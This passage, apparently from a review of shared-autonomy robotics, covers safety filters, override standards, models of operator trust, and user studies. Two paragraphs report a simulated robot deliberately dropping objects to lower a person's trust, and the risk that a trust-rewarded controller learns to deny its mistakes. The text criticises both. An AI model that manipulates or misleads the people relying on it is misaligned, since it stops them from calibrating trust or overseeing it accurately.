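If measurements are perfect and the brakes respond at once, both filters keep the tool out of the vessel. The last-resort filter stops the tool exactly at the wall, while the barrier filter lets it keep approaching more and more slowly without reaching the wall. This gentler approach takes the operator longer. Moving from 25 mm to 2 mm away takes about 1.3 seconds with the barrier filter and under half a second with the last-resort filter.

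If the tool is 3 mm closer to the vessel than the robot's sensors indicate, both filters fail. The last-resort filter intervenes only at a measured distance of 2.5 mm, when the tool is already half a millimeter past the wall. The tool therefore hits the vessel at full speed and stops 3 mm inside. With the barrier filter, the tool hits more slowly, but the filter still allows 6 mm/s at the wall because the measured distance there is 3 mm. If the operator keeps pushing, the tool eventually goes almost 3 mm inside.

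A delay affects the two filters differently. Suppose the position is accurate but each correction takes effect 100 milliseconds late. A tool at full speed travels 5 mm in that time. The last-resort filter triggers the brakes 2.5 mm from the wall, but they engage when the tool is already 2.5 mm inside the vessel, and it stops 5 mm inside. With the barrier filter, the tool starts to slow at 20 mm from the wall instead of 25, so it briefly moves faster than the rule permits. It still never reaches the wall, because it starts slowing far enough away.

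| Fault | Barrier filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm position error | Touches at 6 mm/s, creeps up to 3 mm inside | Hits at 50 mm/s, stops 3 mm inside |
| 100 ms delay | Never touches | Hits at 50 mm/s, stops 5 mm inside |
| Both | Touches at about 8 mm/s, creeps up to 3 mm inside | Hits at 50 mm/s, stops 8 mm inside |

The barrier filter tolerates the delay because its rule is cautious, not because its corrections are smooth. If the rule allowed a speed of ten times the distance to the wall, the filter would not act until the tool was 5 mm away, and with the same delay the tool would reach the wall at full speed.

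A last-resort filter can also tolerate both the delay and the position error if its designer adds a buffer. It would have to start braking at a measured distance of 10.5 mm, allowing 2.5 mm for stopping, 5 mm for the delay and 3 mm for the position error. When the measurement was correct, the filter would stop the tool 3 mm early.

Slowing down recovers only some of this lost space. At 10 mm/s, the tool travels just 1 mm during the delay and needs 0.1 mm to stop, but the sensors could still be wrong by 3 mm. A surgeon who needs to work 2 mm from the vessel can't do so under a filter that allows for that error, however slowly the tool moves. Only better sensing can make the limit both strict and unobtrusive at that distance.

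### Filtering after the blend

BarrierIK, the filter that Guler and colleagues placed after the blend, searches for joint angles that bring the hand close to the blended target while keeping every part of the arm from getting too near an obstacle. A check on the hand's position alone would not protect the elbow and forearm.

For each obstacle, BarrierIK defines h as the shortest distance between the arm and the obstacle, minus a required clearance. A small change in the joint angles must satisfy

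change in h ≥ −(γh + βh³)

where γ and β are positive numbers that the designer chooses. As h shrinks, so does the amount by which the next step may reduce it. The symbol γ works the opposite way round from the one in the racing filter, because a larger value here lets the arm approach an obstacle faster.

Guler and colleagues compared this constraint with a soft penalty on closeness, leaving the other objectives unchanged, in 40 simulated runs in each of two scenes. The first scene was a shelf-like frame, a deliberately harsh test because the arm's required path cut slightly into the frame's edges. There the arm averaged 16.8 collisions with the constraint and 19.3 with the penalty. Among moving obstacles, it averaged 2.05 with the constraint and 1.55 with the penalty. The constraint did not consistently reduce the number of collisions, but it did make them shorter and shallower.

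BarrierIK did not prevent every collision because it enforces its constraint imperfectly. It moves the arm in separate steps, and its solver treats curved motion as straight over each step. When a one-meter link turns by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, its tip ends up 1.25 mm from the straight-line estimate. The solver also accepts answers that satisfy the constraint only to within a small tolerance.

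Moving obstacles are also difficult because BarrierIK doesn't estimate their speed. Smaller steps and a larger clearance would reduce the remaining violations, but the larger clearance would also put more of the workspace out of reach. The arm already moved more jerkily with the constraint than with the penalty, which could be a problem in delicate contact work.

### What a guarantee assumes

A proof that a filter keeps a robot safe applies to a mathematical model of the robot. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real system departs significantly from its model. If worn brakes slow the surgical tool at 250 mm/s² instead of 500, it needs 5 mm to stop. A last-resort filter still set for 2.5 mm will brake too late, and the tool will hit the vessel at about 35 mm/s. With a learned filter, the estimate of Q must also be correct. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their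 theoretical guarantee depends on this, and they did not try to prove that their estimate is correct.

The standard barrier condition also assumes that the filter has an exact measurement of the state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to systems with limited actuation and only an estimate of their state. Such methods still require a bound on the estimation error. If an engineer allows for 3 mm of error and blood on the camera causes 6 mm, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

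*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that when there is a delay, a filter can't change commands already on their way to the machine. It has to predict the state in which its next command will arrive, and the commands already sent have to be safe by themselves. If the prediction error is large, the method guarantees only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set, which grows with the error. For the vessel, the guarantee could be that the tool goes no more than a few millimeters inside.

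Real connections are worse than a constant 100-millisecond delay because their delays often vary and some data never arrive. The studies reviewed in *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* found that round-trip delays of about 300 milliseconds measurably harmed operators' performance. At full speed, the surgical tool would travel 15 mm in that time.

Engineers can keep much of this delay from affecting the guarantee by running the filter on the robot's side of the connection, where it checks late commands against fresh measurements. The operator still sees a delayed image, though. If the tool stops for an obstacle that hasn't appeared on the screen yet, the operator may conclude that the filter has made a mistake.

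Even with perfect sensing, an accurate model and no delay, the guarantee depends on the limit being drawn correctly. If nobody has marked a vessel, the tool can cut it without crossing the limit.

### Who sets the limits and who may suspend them

For factory robots, the main international standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers its integration into a particular workplace. Likewise, the manufacturer provides functions such as speed limits and software boundaries, and the integrator sets them for the task. The revised Part 1 avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative, not a robot by itself.

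The European Union listed both parts as harmonized standards on September 7, 2026, so robots that conform to them are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, every application must have an emergency stop and a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to 250 mm/s or less. That is slow for a factory but five times the speed of the tool in the vessel example.

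The standard also sets how reliable each safety function must be. The default for the reduced-speed function is performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours, though a designer may depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment. This level covers failures of the control system, not badly chosen limits, but learned filters are still far from demonstrating comparable reliability. In the trials with human drivers, 29 people used the barrier filter for ten minutes each, a little under five hours in total.

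Factory operators have little freedom to lift these limits. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the 2025 text calls for a selector that can be locked in each operating mode, for example with a removable key or an access code. Part 2 of the ISO standard also has separate clauses on overriding protective devices and on muting them, which means suspending them automatically for a short time, for instance to let a pallet through a light curtain.

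Most of the high-risk work for which engineers want shared autonomy falls outside this standard. Part 1 excludes medical, underwater, military and space robots, along with the hazards of nuclear sites, and Part 2 also excludes medical uses. A separate international standard, IEC 80601-2-77, covers the basic safety of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Responsibility is also divided differently in knee surgery than in a factory, because the surgeon who works against the boundary also planned it. The surgeon knows the reasons for the limit better than a factory operator would, but a second person may not have checked it.

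Fighter pilots have the most freedom to suspend a limit. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that let a pilot turn off the ground-collision system, interrupt a recovery, and choose between levels of protection. A strong argument for this freedom is that a filter can cause harm when its assumptions fail. With a faulty navigation unit, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, the system monitors its own components and disables itself when it detects a fault, but it can miss faults.

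The argument against an off switch is that an operator in trouble may be the person least able to judge whether the filter is wrong. A pilot who has lost track of which way is up would mistake a correct recovery for a malfunction. Requiring a key or an access code prevents the operator from hastily switching the filter off, but it also stops an operator who has correctly spotted a fault from acting in the second or two available.

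## Models of when an operator should and does trust the robot

An operator who can override a robot has to judge when that is worth doing. In the simplest model, the operator should accept the robot's action when its expected cost is lower than that of taking over. Let r be the robot's chance of success, m the operator's chance by hand, C the cost of a failure and e the effort of overriding. Accepting then costs (1 − r)·C on average, and taking over costs (1 − m)·C + e, so the operator should accept when

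r > m − e/C

Suppose a robot has to close valves in a burning plant while an operator watches by camera. A failure carries a penalty of 100, and overriding the robot carries a penalty of 1. The operator succeeds in 90 percent of cases under manual control, whatever the conditions. The air is clear in 80 percent of cases, and the robot succeeds in 95 percent of those but in only 70 percent of cases with smoke. The operator should let the robot act when its probability of success is above 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, which means accepting in clear air and taking over in smoke.

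| Operator's rule | Cost in clear air | Cost in smoke | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Always take over | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Accept only in clear air | 5 | 11 | 6.2 |

Overall, the robot succeeds in 90 percent of cases. An operator whose trust matched that figure would accept every time, because 0.90 is above the threshold. The average loss would then be 10 per case instead of 6.2, because the operator's trust is calibrated only on average. Noticing the smoke doesn't help if it barely changes the operator's trust. An operator whose estimate of the robot's chance of success fell from 0.92 in clear air to 0.90 in smoke would still accept in both. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in a machine's capability produce only small differences in trust.

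The operator doesn't need to judge the conditions perfectly. One who correctly tells clear air from smoke nine times in ten would have an expected loss of about 7.1 per case. Even being right six times in ten is slightly better than always accepting, at 9.6.

Operators also need an accurate view of their own skill. If the operator in this example believed they succeeded 97 percent of the time, their threshold would be 0.96 and they would take over even in clear air, with a loss of 11 per case. If they believed their success rate was 70 percent, they would accept in smoke as well as in clear air, and the loss would be 10.

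Higher stakes raise the threshold toward the operator's own success rate but never above it. Danger alone is therefore no reason to require the robot to outperform the operator. There is a reason if the robot's failures do more damage than the operator's, for instance because people notice them later. If a robot's failure carried a loss of 250 and an operator's still carried a loss of 100, relying on the robot in clear air would have an expected loss of 12.5, and the operator should always take over.

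Lee and See warn that calculations like these show how much people ought to trust a machine but may not describe how trust develops. Even experts rarely compare their options this exhaustively.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray built an early descriptive model from experiments on a simulated pasteurization plant, where operators could run each of three controls by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) recorded how much the operators trusted the controllers, how confident they were in their manual control, and which controls they left on automatic.

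The first of the model's two steps predicts trust from previous trust, performance and faults, as *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) summarizes it. Because some trust carries over from one trial to the next, a fault affects trust most at first and then less and less. If 70 percent of a change carried over, a fault that lowered trust by 10 points would leave it 7 points lower one trial later and 3.4 points lower after three trials. According to Lee and See, trust recovers like this after a one-off failure, but a persistent fault keeps lowering it until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

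The second step uses operators' trust, their self-confidence and a fixed bias for each person to predict whether they use the automatic controllers. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in use. Operators tended to choose manual control when they were confident in themselves and had little trust in the controller. This resembles the cost rule above, with beliefs in place of true success rates. These beliefs can be biased. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

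Trust and use also reinforce each other. An operator can't see how well an automatic controller works while it is switched off, so low trust may persist after an engineer has fixed the fault that caused it. Lee and See suggest that this feedback can drive people to fully manual or fully automatic control, and that a small difference in initial trust may determine which.

### Estimating trust from behavior

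Asking operators to rate their trust every few seconds would be impractical. OPTIMo, a model that Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, estimates trust largely from events during the task. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) evaluated the model on data from 21 roboticists supervising a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and similar boundaries. The roboticists could take over the steering at any time.

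OPTIMo assigns a probability to every level of operator trust from 0 to 1. It uses the robot's estimate of its own performance, whether the operator is steering, and whether there is another reason to steer, such as a new target. It also uses button presses with which the operator reports that trust was gained, lost or unchanged, and a trust rating after each session.

Every three seconds, the model first moves its estimate according to performance:

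expected trust = previous trust + b + w·p + d·(p − previous p)

where p is the robot's performance from 0 to 1, and b, w and d are numbers fitted to each operator. The model then lowers the probability of any level of trust that doesn't fit what the operator did. A takeover, for example, makes low trust more likely.

For one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance. It fell by 0.0118 when the robot first failed and by 0.0089 for each further three seconds of failure. By these figures, making up for nine seconds of failure would take a little over 12 seconds of good performance.

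Small changes in trust greatly changed the same participant's chance of taking over. When trust was steady, the fitted model gives a 99.6 percent chance of a takeover at a trust level of 0.80 but about 9 percent at 0.85. A sudden fall of 0.004 also made a takeover almost certain, and the robot's first failure caused a fall three times as large. This person's takeovers may therefore have depended more on what happened in the last few seconds than on their overall opinion of the robot.

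OPTIMo predicted the participants' ratings with a typical error of 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once a session. A version of Lee and Moray's model fitted to each participant, using no outside measurements of performance, had an error of 0.32, but a single version fitted to everyone, using those measurements, had an error of only 0.14. OPTIMo's three-second estimates correlated significantly with the ratings for just a third of participants, and a running total of their button presses did so for slightly more. These comparisons are rough because each participant gave only five ratings in the test sessions.

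### Planning with trust as a hidden state

A robot can also take trust into account when choosing its actions. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part was the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. A robot arm cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The robot inferred trust from these choices and their outcomes.

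The team scored 3 points if the robot cleared the glass, −9 if it dropped it and 0 if the person stepped in. A person trying to maximize the score should therefore leave the glass to the robot only if it is more than 75 percent likely to succeed. For the can, with scores of 2 and −4, the threshold is 67 percent. Dropping a bottle carried no penalty, so any chance of success was enough to leave it to the robot.

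In the model, people follow this logic imperfectly. They let the robot continue with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score they expect from doing so. Someone who thinks the robot has a 90 percent chance of succeeding with the glass expects a score of 1.8 and would let it continue 86 percent of the time.

To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues had 222 people watch videos of the robot online and rate their trust after each object. Trust rose after a success and fell after a failure, and the fall was larger when trust had been high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly. Including trust improved the model's fit to people's choices only modestly, raising the log-likelihood from −156.4 to −153.4, even though it added at least three parameters.

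The planner was nevertheless useful. In tests with 201 people online and 20 with a real arm, it moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. With the planner, people working with the real arm stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass and never for the can. The robot always succeeded in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots, which suggests that much of the benefit came from leaving the risky objects until trust had grown.

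Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot with a 90 percent chance of dropping the glass. The best plan was to reach for the can first, to see whether the person would step in. If the person didn't, the robot deliberately dropped bottles so the person would trust it less and take the glass themselves. This plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximized trust.

The simulation gives a good reason not to simply maximize trust. But the robot's deliberate failures mislead the person about how well it handles bottles in order to correct their view of how well it handles glasses. High-risk work also involves few objects that a robot can drop safely. A warning about the glass would be more honest and more specific, though this arm could not speak.

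### How quickly trust changes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a beta distribution based on separate running totals of good and bad experiences. In a simple version, both totals start at 1 and trust is the good total's share of the sum. A failure then lowers trust from 0.91 to 0.83 after nine successes, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 after 99. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) favors this kind of model because it captures how trust settles as people keep working with the same robot.

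This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that high trust falls further. Both could be true, because someone can trust a robot highly after five objects, without a long record to soften the effect of a failure.

People also differ in how they respond to good and bad performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models to supervisors in a 51-participant study. It classed 59.2 percent as ambivalent, 32.6 percent as pessimistic and 8.2 percent as optimistic, and interpreted this as evidence that some people respond symmetrically while others do not. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) modeled both trust and engagement in supervisors who tracked targets as a second task. Separating the two is useful because a busy supervisor may leave a robot alone without trusting it.

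In the models above, the operator overrides the robot, whereas a safety filter overrides the operator, and it isn't obvious how its interventions should affect modeled trust. An operator who believes an intervention prevented a collision would probably trust the filter more, while one who considers it a nuisance activation would probably trust the filter less, even if the filter did the same thing in both cases. A last-resort filter also acts so rarely that these models would have almost no evidence for updating trust.

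### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires. Chen and colleagues used four questions from Bonnie Muir, which ask how predictable the robot is, how much a person can count on it, whether it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. Guo and Yang criticize the common practice of asking only at the end of an experiment, because this misses changes in trust during the experiment. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that two people can give the same rating at one moment even though their trust is changing differently.

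Many studies of shared autonomy measure workload instead of trust. Hagenow and colleagues found that the most common evaluation tool was the NASA task load index, a workload questionnaire. But workload is a poor substitute for trust. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), Pan, Eden and colleagues tested 24 people steering a robot remotely and found that the level of autonomy affected both workload and trust, with no clear interaction between the two.

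Whether people take over from a robot does not always reflect how much they trust it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people let the robot move bottles even when they trusted it little, because a mistake had no consequences. How often people check on a machine is another clue to their trust. In a 1996 study of automatic controllers, Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it.

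Some researchers try to infer trust from physiological signals. *TIP* (2023) describes how Hu and colleagues classified trust and distrust from brain activity and skin responses. But skin responses also reflect other emotions. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which people's skin conductance rose before risky choices, even before they recognized the risk. A surgeon guiding a tool past a blood vessel might show the same response whether or not they trust the filter.

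Random error accounts for only some of the disagreement. In Xu's data, longer time windows improved OPTIMo's predictions of trust ratings, but its predictions of takeovers got slightly worse as the windows grew from one second to 10 or 20 seconds. Xu's explanation is that ratings summarize everything a person has experienced, while takeovers are reactions to events. An operator could sincerely rate a filter highly and still resist it when it brakes unexpectedly.

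Takeovers are closer to what matters for safety, but counting them alone does not show whether trust is calibrated. In the valve example, an operator who took over in a random 20 percent of cases would have the same takeover rate as one who took over only in smoke, but an average loss of 10.2 per case instead of 6.2. Researchers also need to record the conditions of each takeover.

### Controllers that respond to trust

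The main argument for adapting a robot to its operator's trust is that undertrust wastes good assistance. In the valve example, an operator who always takes over loses 4.8 more per case than necessary. A controller that raised trust in all conditions would reduce this excess loss by only 1, because the operator would then accept the robot's help in smoke too. To eliminate all of it, the controller has to raise trust only in clear air.

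Xu built a controller that reacts when OPTIMo detects a large loss of trust. The robot slows down and smooths its steering, which makes it look hesitant and prompts the operator to help. It returns to normal once trust recovers. Xu had 46 people supervise a simulated drone to test a mild version, which cut speed to 80 percent, and a strong version, which cut it to 60 percent.

Participants trusted the mild version most and the strong version least, and many found the strong one frustratingly slow. The mild version ranked significantly better on trust and perceived collaboration combined, but the evidence that it led on task performance and workload was weak (p = 0.061). In a follow-up with 12 people in a self-driving research vehicle, participants again trusted the mild version more on average than a robot without the adaptation, but they took over from both about equally often.

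Other models help a robot decide what to tell or ask its operator. *When To Seek Help* (2024) estimates trust to predict whether a supervisor will intervene, and the robot plans its requests for help accordingly. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that a long explanation repaired low trust most effectively, while denial best prevented trust from falling after a failure. A controller rewarded for keeping trust high could therefore learn to deny its mistakes, which would prevent the operator from calibrating trust. Both that paper and *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* leave using live trust estimates to control a robot for future research.

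*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) suggests a less manipulative approach, in which the robot shows the operator which goal it has inferred. It tested different ways of doing this and found that showing the goal helped the operator and robot settle on a shared intent faster. Trust depended on getting information suited to the task, and the robot did not need to disclose everything it had inferred.

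In two-way schemes, the robot also rates the person. *Trust or Not?* (Hannum, Li and Wang, 2020) proposed a model of a robot's trust in its human partner. Such a model could help in the valve example. If exhaustion cut the operator's success rate to 60 percent, the expected loss in smoke would be 41 if the operator took over and 30 if the robot stayed in charge. A controller that used only the robot's poor performance in smoke would wrongly hand control to the operator.

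*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) offers little evidence that operators resent a robot that can take the initiative. Average trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 over five trials when both the robot and the operator could switch the level of autonomy. When only the operator could switch it, average trust went from 4.35 to 4.55, which was not a significant change.

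### Keeping the limit fixed

Some controllers use a trust score to adjust the safety filter. In *Trust-aware Safe Control for Autonomous Navigation* (2023), the robot scores a nearby human. A low score changes the rate in a control barrier function so that the robot keeps farther away, but a minimum safety margin applies at every score. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) and its successor, *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023), apply a similar method between robots. One robot gives another a higher score if the other's motion leaves plenty of room to satisfy the safety condition, and relaxes the condition as the score rises.

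These scores are evidence about danger, because the way another robot moves helps predict whether it will cause a collision. An operator's confidence in their own robot, by contrast, doesn't change the distance to a blood vessel or how hard the tool can brake. It may also be highest when the operator has missed a problem, as with the operator who trusts the valve robot at its average rate even in smoke. Loosening a limit in response to that confidence would remove protection when the operator was least likely to step in.

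Letting the tool approach the boundary faster, without moving the boundary, would not solve this problem. If high trust raised the permitted speed toward the vessel from twice the remaining distance per second to ten times, the filter would no longer tolerate the 100-millisecond delay, as the vessel example showed. With the 3 mm position error, the tool would touch the vessel at 30 mm/s instead of 6 mm/s.

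Errors in estimating trust add to the danger. If a designer let the required clearance shrink linearly from 5 mm at zero trust to 1 mm at full trust, OPTIMo's typical error of 0.16 would change the clearance by 0.64 mm. Overestimates of trust would make the clearance too small.

An operator who knows that an obstacle on the robot's map is no longer there can report it directly, and the robot can check the report against its sensors. A general estimate of trust doesn't identify which obstacle is missing, or whether the operator has seen anything. This weakens the best argument for flexible limits, which is that the operator may know something the robot doesn't. Another argument for them is that a rigid limit could lead a frustrated operator to switch the whole filter off.

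Designers can adapt the robot's assistance to the operator's trust without changing the safety limit. Xu's controller changes only the robot's own commands, and high trust never makes the robot faster than normal. Chen and colleagues' planner changes the order of tasks. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines a similar hidden-trust model with formal requirements for the robot's plan. Sha and colleagues' copilot has no model of trust, but a scaling factor sets the size of its corrections, and the arm has a separate safety threshold for force. A designer could therefore tie the scaling factor to the operator's trust without changing the force at which the arm stops.

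## Experiments on assistance that overrides the operator

A last-resort filter and a barrier filter can enforce the same safety limit but correct the operator in different ways, so researchers can compare the two kinds of correction while keeping the limit fixed. Oh and colleagues, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, did this with 83 people in a car-racing simulator.

### Two filters on a racing circuit

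The volunteers came from the university and were unpaid. Each drove a simulated BMW racing car around Silverstone, a British circuit, using a steering wheel and pedals. The only other car was a less powerful Mazda, which encouraged them to try overtaking. On average, the volunteers had experience of ordinary driving but little or none of racing.

The team gave 29 people the smooth barrier filter, 29 the last-resort filter and 25 no filter, keeping the groups' average experience similar. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, then five more without help. Before the ten-minute session, the team told all three groups only that they might receive help from an AI, to separate the effect of a filter from that of expecting help. Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety, and arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction.

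The smooth filter changed the driver's commands for 30.3 percent of the session, and the last-resort filter changed them for 19.7 percent. But the smooth filter's changes were smaller, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 for the last-resort filter on a scale that combines steering, throttle and brake.

After each session, drivers rated how far they agreed with statements, from 1 to 5. They rated the assistant itself only after the ten-minute session. The table compares the smooth filter with the two alternatives during that session.

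| Measure | Smooth filter against last-resort filter | Smooth filter against no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | No significant difference | Significantly fewer |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Feeling of control | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
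| Smoothness of the drive | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Trust in the assistant | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Competence of the assistant | No significant difference | Significantly higher |

Drivers with the smooth filter almost never failed (left the track or hit the other car). The improvement over no filter came mostly from staying on the track. Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the difference in collisions was not significant. They had trained the filters to treat the other car as part of the surroundings, not as an opponent that might swerve into the driver. Drivers also tried to overtake in unsuitable places and often ran off the track without touching the other car, so the count of collisions without a filter may have been too low.

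The smooth filter intervened about one and a half times as often as the last-resort filter, yet drivers felt more in control with it. This counts against the common assumption that the filter that acts least often is the least intrusive. In this task, the size of corrections seems to have mattered more than their frequency. Drivers with no filter felt most in control, though not significantly more than those with the smooth filter. They were less satisfied, probably partly because each failure put the car back on the track at a standstill.

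The comparison put the last-resort filter at a slight disadvantage. When that filter took over, a neural network drove the car, and its training had not rewarded smooth driving, so some of the roughness that drivers disliked may have come from the network rather than the filter's late timing. The team had also adjusted the smooth filter for control and comfort after trying it themselves, but the last-resort filter had no such setting. A last-resort filter with a gentler fallback might have scored better.

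A filter that takes over for two minutes in ten is also very different from one that a pilot may never see in action. The racing study can therefore show whether people resent abrupt corrections when they are frequent, but not whether people grow careless about a limit they have forgotten.

### Trust and over-reliance in the racing study

Drivers rated their agreement with "I trusted the AI Assistant to keep me safe throughout the race" and with a statement about feeling uneasy that the assistant would cause an accident. The team reversed the second rating and averaged the two to get a trust score. Trust was significantly higher with the smooth filter than with no filter. Trust with the last-resort filter fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

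The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether people trust a smooth filter more than an abrupt one or trust both equally, although Oh and colleagues offer an explanation for why people would trust the smooth one more. With 29 people in each group, a standard test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation slightly more than half the time.

The significant result is also less informative than it looks. Drivers in the group with no filter were rating an assistant that didn't exist, so the result means only that people trusted a working filter more than a nonexistent one. It is more surprising that trust in the last-resort filter was not significantly higher than in the group with no filter, since its failure rate was statistically indistinguishable from the smooth filter's. Drivers may have undertrusted the last-resort filter, but a larger sample would be needed to tell.

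Some of the questions were also unreliable. If two statements measure the same thing, people who agree with one should disagree with its opposite. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which for two statements with equal spread is

alpha = 2r/(1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the two scores after reversing the negative one. Alpha was 0.683 for trust, just under the usual threshold of 0.70, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. Feeling of control, smoothness and satisfaction all passed the threshold. But alpha was only 0.175 for predictability, a correlation of about 0.1.

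Drivers rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than the absent assistant, and Oh and colleagues use unpredictability to explain the lower trust. The predictability score averaged drivers' ratings of two statements: that the assistant's actions were predictable and that they were sometimes surprising. A driver could reasonably agree with both, so the average has no clear meaning.

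The final session, without a filter, was meant to reveal over-reliance. Drivers who had never had a filter improved their average lap time with each session. Both filter groups were fastest in the middle session, when only the smooth-filter group averaged under three minutes. Both groups slowed down once the filter was off and ended up slightly slower than the group that had never had one. None of these differences was significant.

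Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter groups may have relied on the help and learned less. This is plausible, but lap times are weak evidence for it. Laps took about three minutes, so most people could complete only one in the last session. Slowing down can also be the right response to losing a safety filter, because it lets the driver take corners more carefully. An over-reliant driver would keep braking too late and leave the track.

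### The BarrierIK study and its missing trust question

Guler and colleagues tested BarrierIK, their safety filter for robot arms, with ten people in virtual reality. Participants used hand controllers to steer a simulated arm through clutter, pick up three colored cubes and put them in a basket. The arm could ignore obstacles, avoid them through a soft penalty, or use BarrierIK. Participants tried all three with and without assistance that blended their commands with the robot's, which made six configurations. They had five attempts at each, with a limit of three minutes and five collisions per attempt.

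At the end, participants ranked the configurations. One group preferred neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance, and another preferred assistance with BarrierIK. These two configurations also had the best average ratings, with assisted BarrierIK slightly ahead, but no pairwise difference was statistically significant. Six configurations make 15 pairs, and ten participants are too few to distinguish among that many unless the differences are very large.

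The split is still a useful warning that an average rating can mislead, because a middling score may come from a group in which half love the system and half would rather do without it. Guler and colleagues think one group valued the predictability of an arm that only follows commands, while the other valued consistent help. They did not test this explanation, for example by checking whether the people who wanted no help were also the most skilled.

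BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest collisions, but it was neither group's favorite. Adding assistance tended to increase collisions when the arm ignored obstacles or used the soft penalty. BarrierIK reduced collisions under assistance, but not to the level it achieved without assistance. Guler and colleagues treat these patterns as trends rather than firm results. If they hold up, a designer who cared only about collisions would keep BarrierIK and remove the assistance.

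Success rates were around 80 percent for most configurations. Assistance with the soft penalty had a lower success rate but looked faster because the team timed only successful attempts, which can make a system look fast when it fails on the slow cases.

The questionnaire didn't measure trust or interference, so it doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that participants reported higher trust and lower interference with the filtered assistance. It had six workload scales, covering mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance, and three more for control, assistance and safety. The safety scale comes closest to measuring trust, but a person can feel safe without trusting the assistance if they are watching the arm closely and are ready to correct it. The abstract's claim of an overall preference for filtered assistance is also too strong, because the rankings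 were split and the ratings did not differ significantly.

### When people prefer the worse-performing system

People do not always want the assistance that gives the best results. In the grasping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, participants felt less in control with the faster of the two systems. They knew the systems only as "method1" and "method2", so the names can't have biased them.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, review several similar results. In one three-week study, people with spinal cord injuries compared steering a robot arm manually with letting it act autonomously. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control. In a study of robot-assisted feeding, participants tended to prefer the modes that took more effort and left them more control.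 In another experiment, users could customize how the system combined their commands with the robot's. They chose settings that performed worse than the best one available, even after trying it.

The three-week study is especially informative because most experiments are too short to rule out unfamiliarity as the reason people dislike automation. But most of these experiments used assistive robots, and a person who has lost the use of their hands may value picking up a cup by themselves for its own sake. An operator closing valves in a burning plant presumably cares more about getting them closed than about doing it unaided.

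Collier and colleagues measured how a robot's help affects the operator's sense of agency, the feeling that the machine does what they intend. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a can. The system blended each participant's command with a robot command that pointed straight at the can, using a weight α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants did not know which weight was in use. Higher weights gave shorter paths but a weaker sense of agency.

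The robot had less power in this experiment than the weights suggest. It influenced only the direction of motion, while the joystick set the speed, and the arm moved only while the participant pushed the stick. Participants still felt the loss of control, so being able to stop the robot at any moment evidently does not give people a full sense of control.

A standard theory from cognitive science explains the loss by proposing that people predict what their action will do and compare the prediction with what happens. The larger the difference they notice, the less they feel that they caused the result. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest using the angle between the operator's command and the robot's actual motion as a live estimate of one part of the sense of agency.

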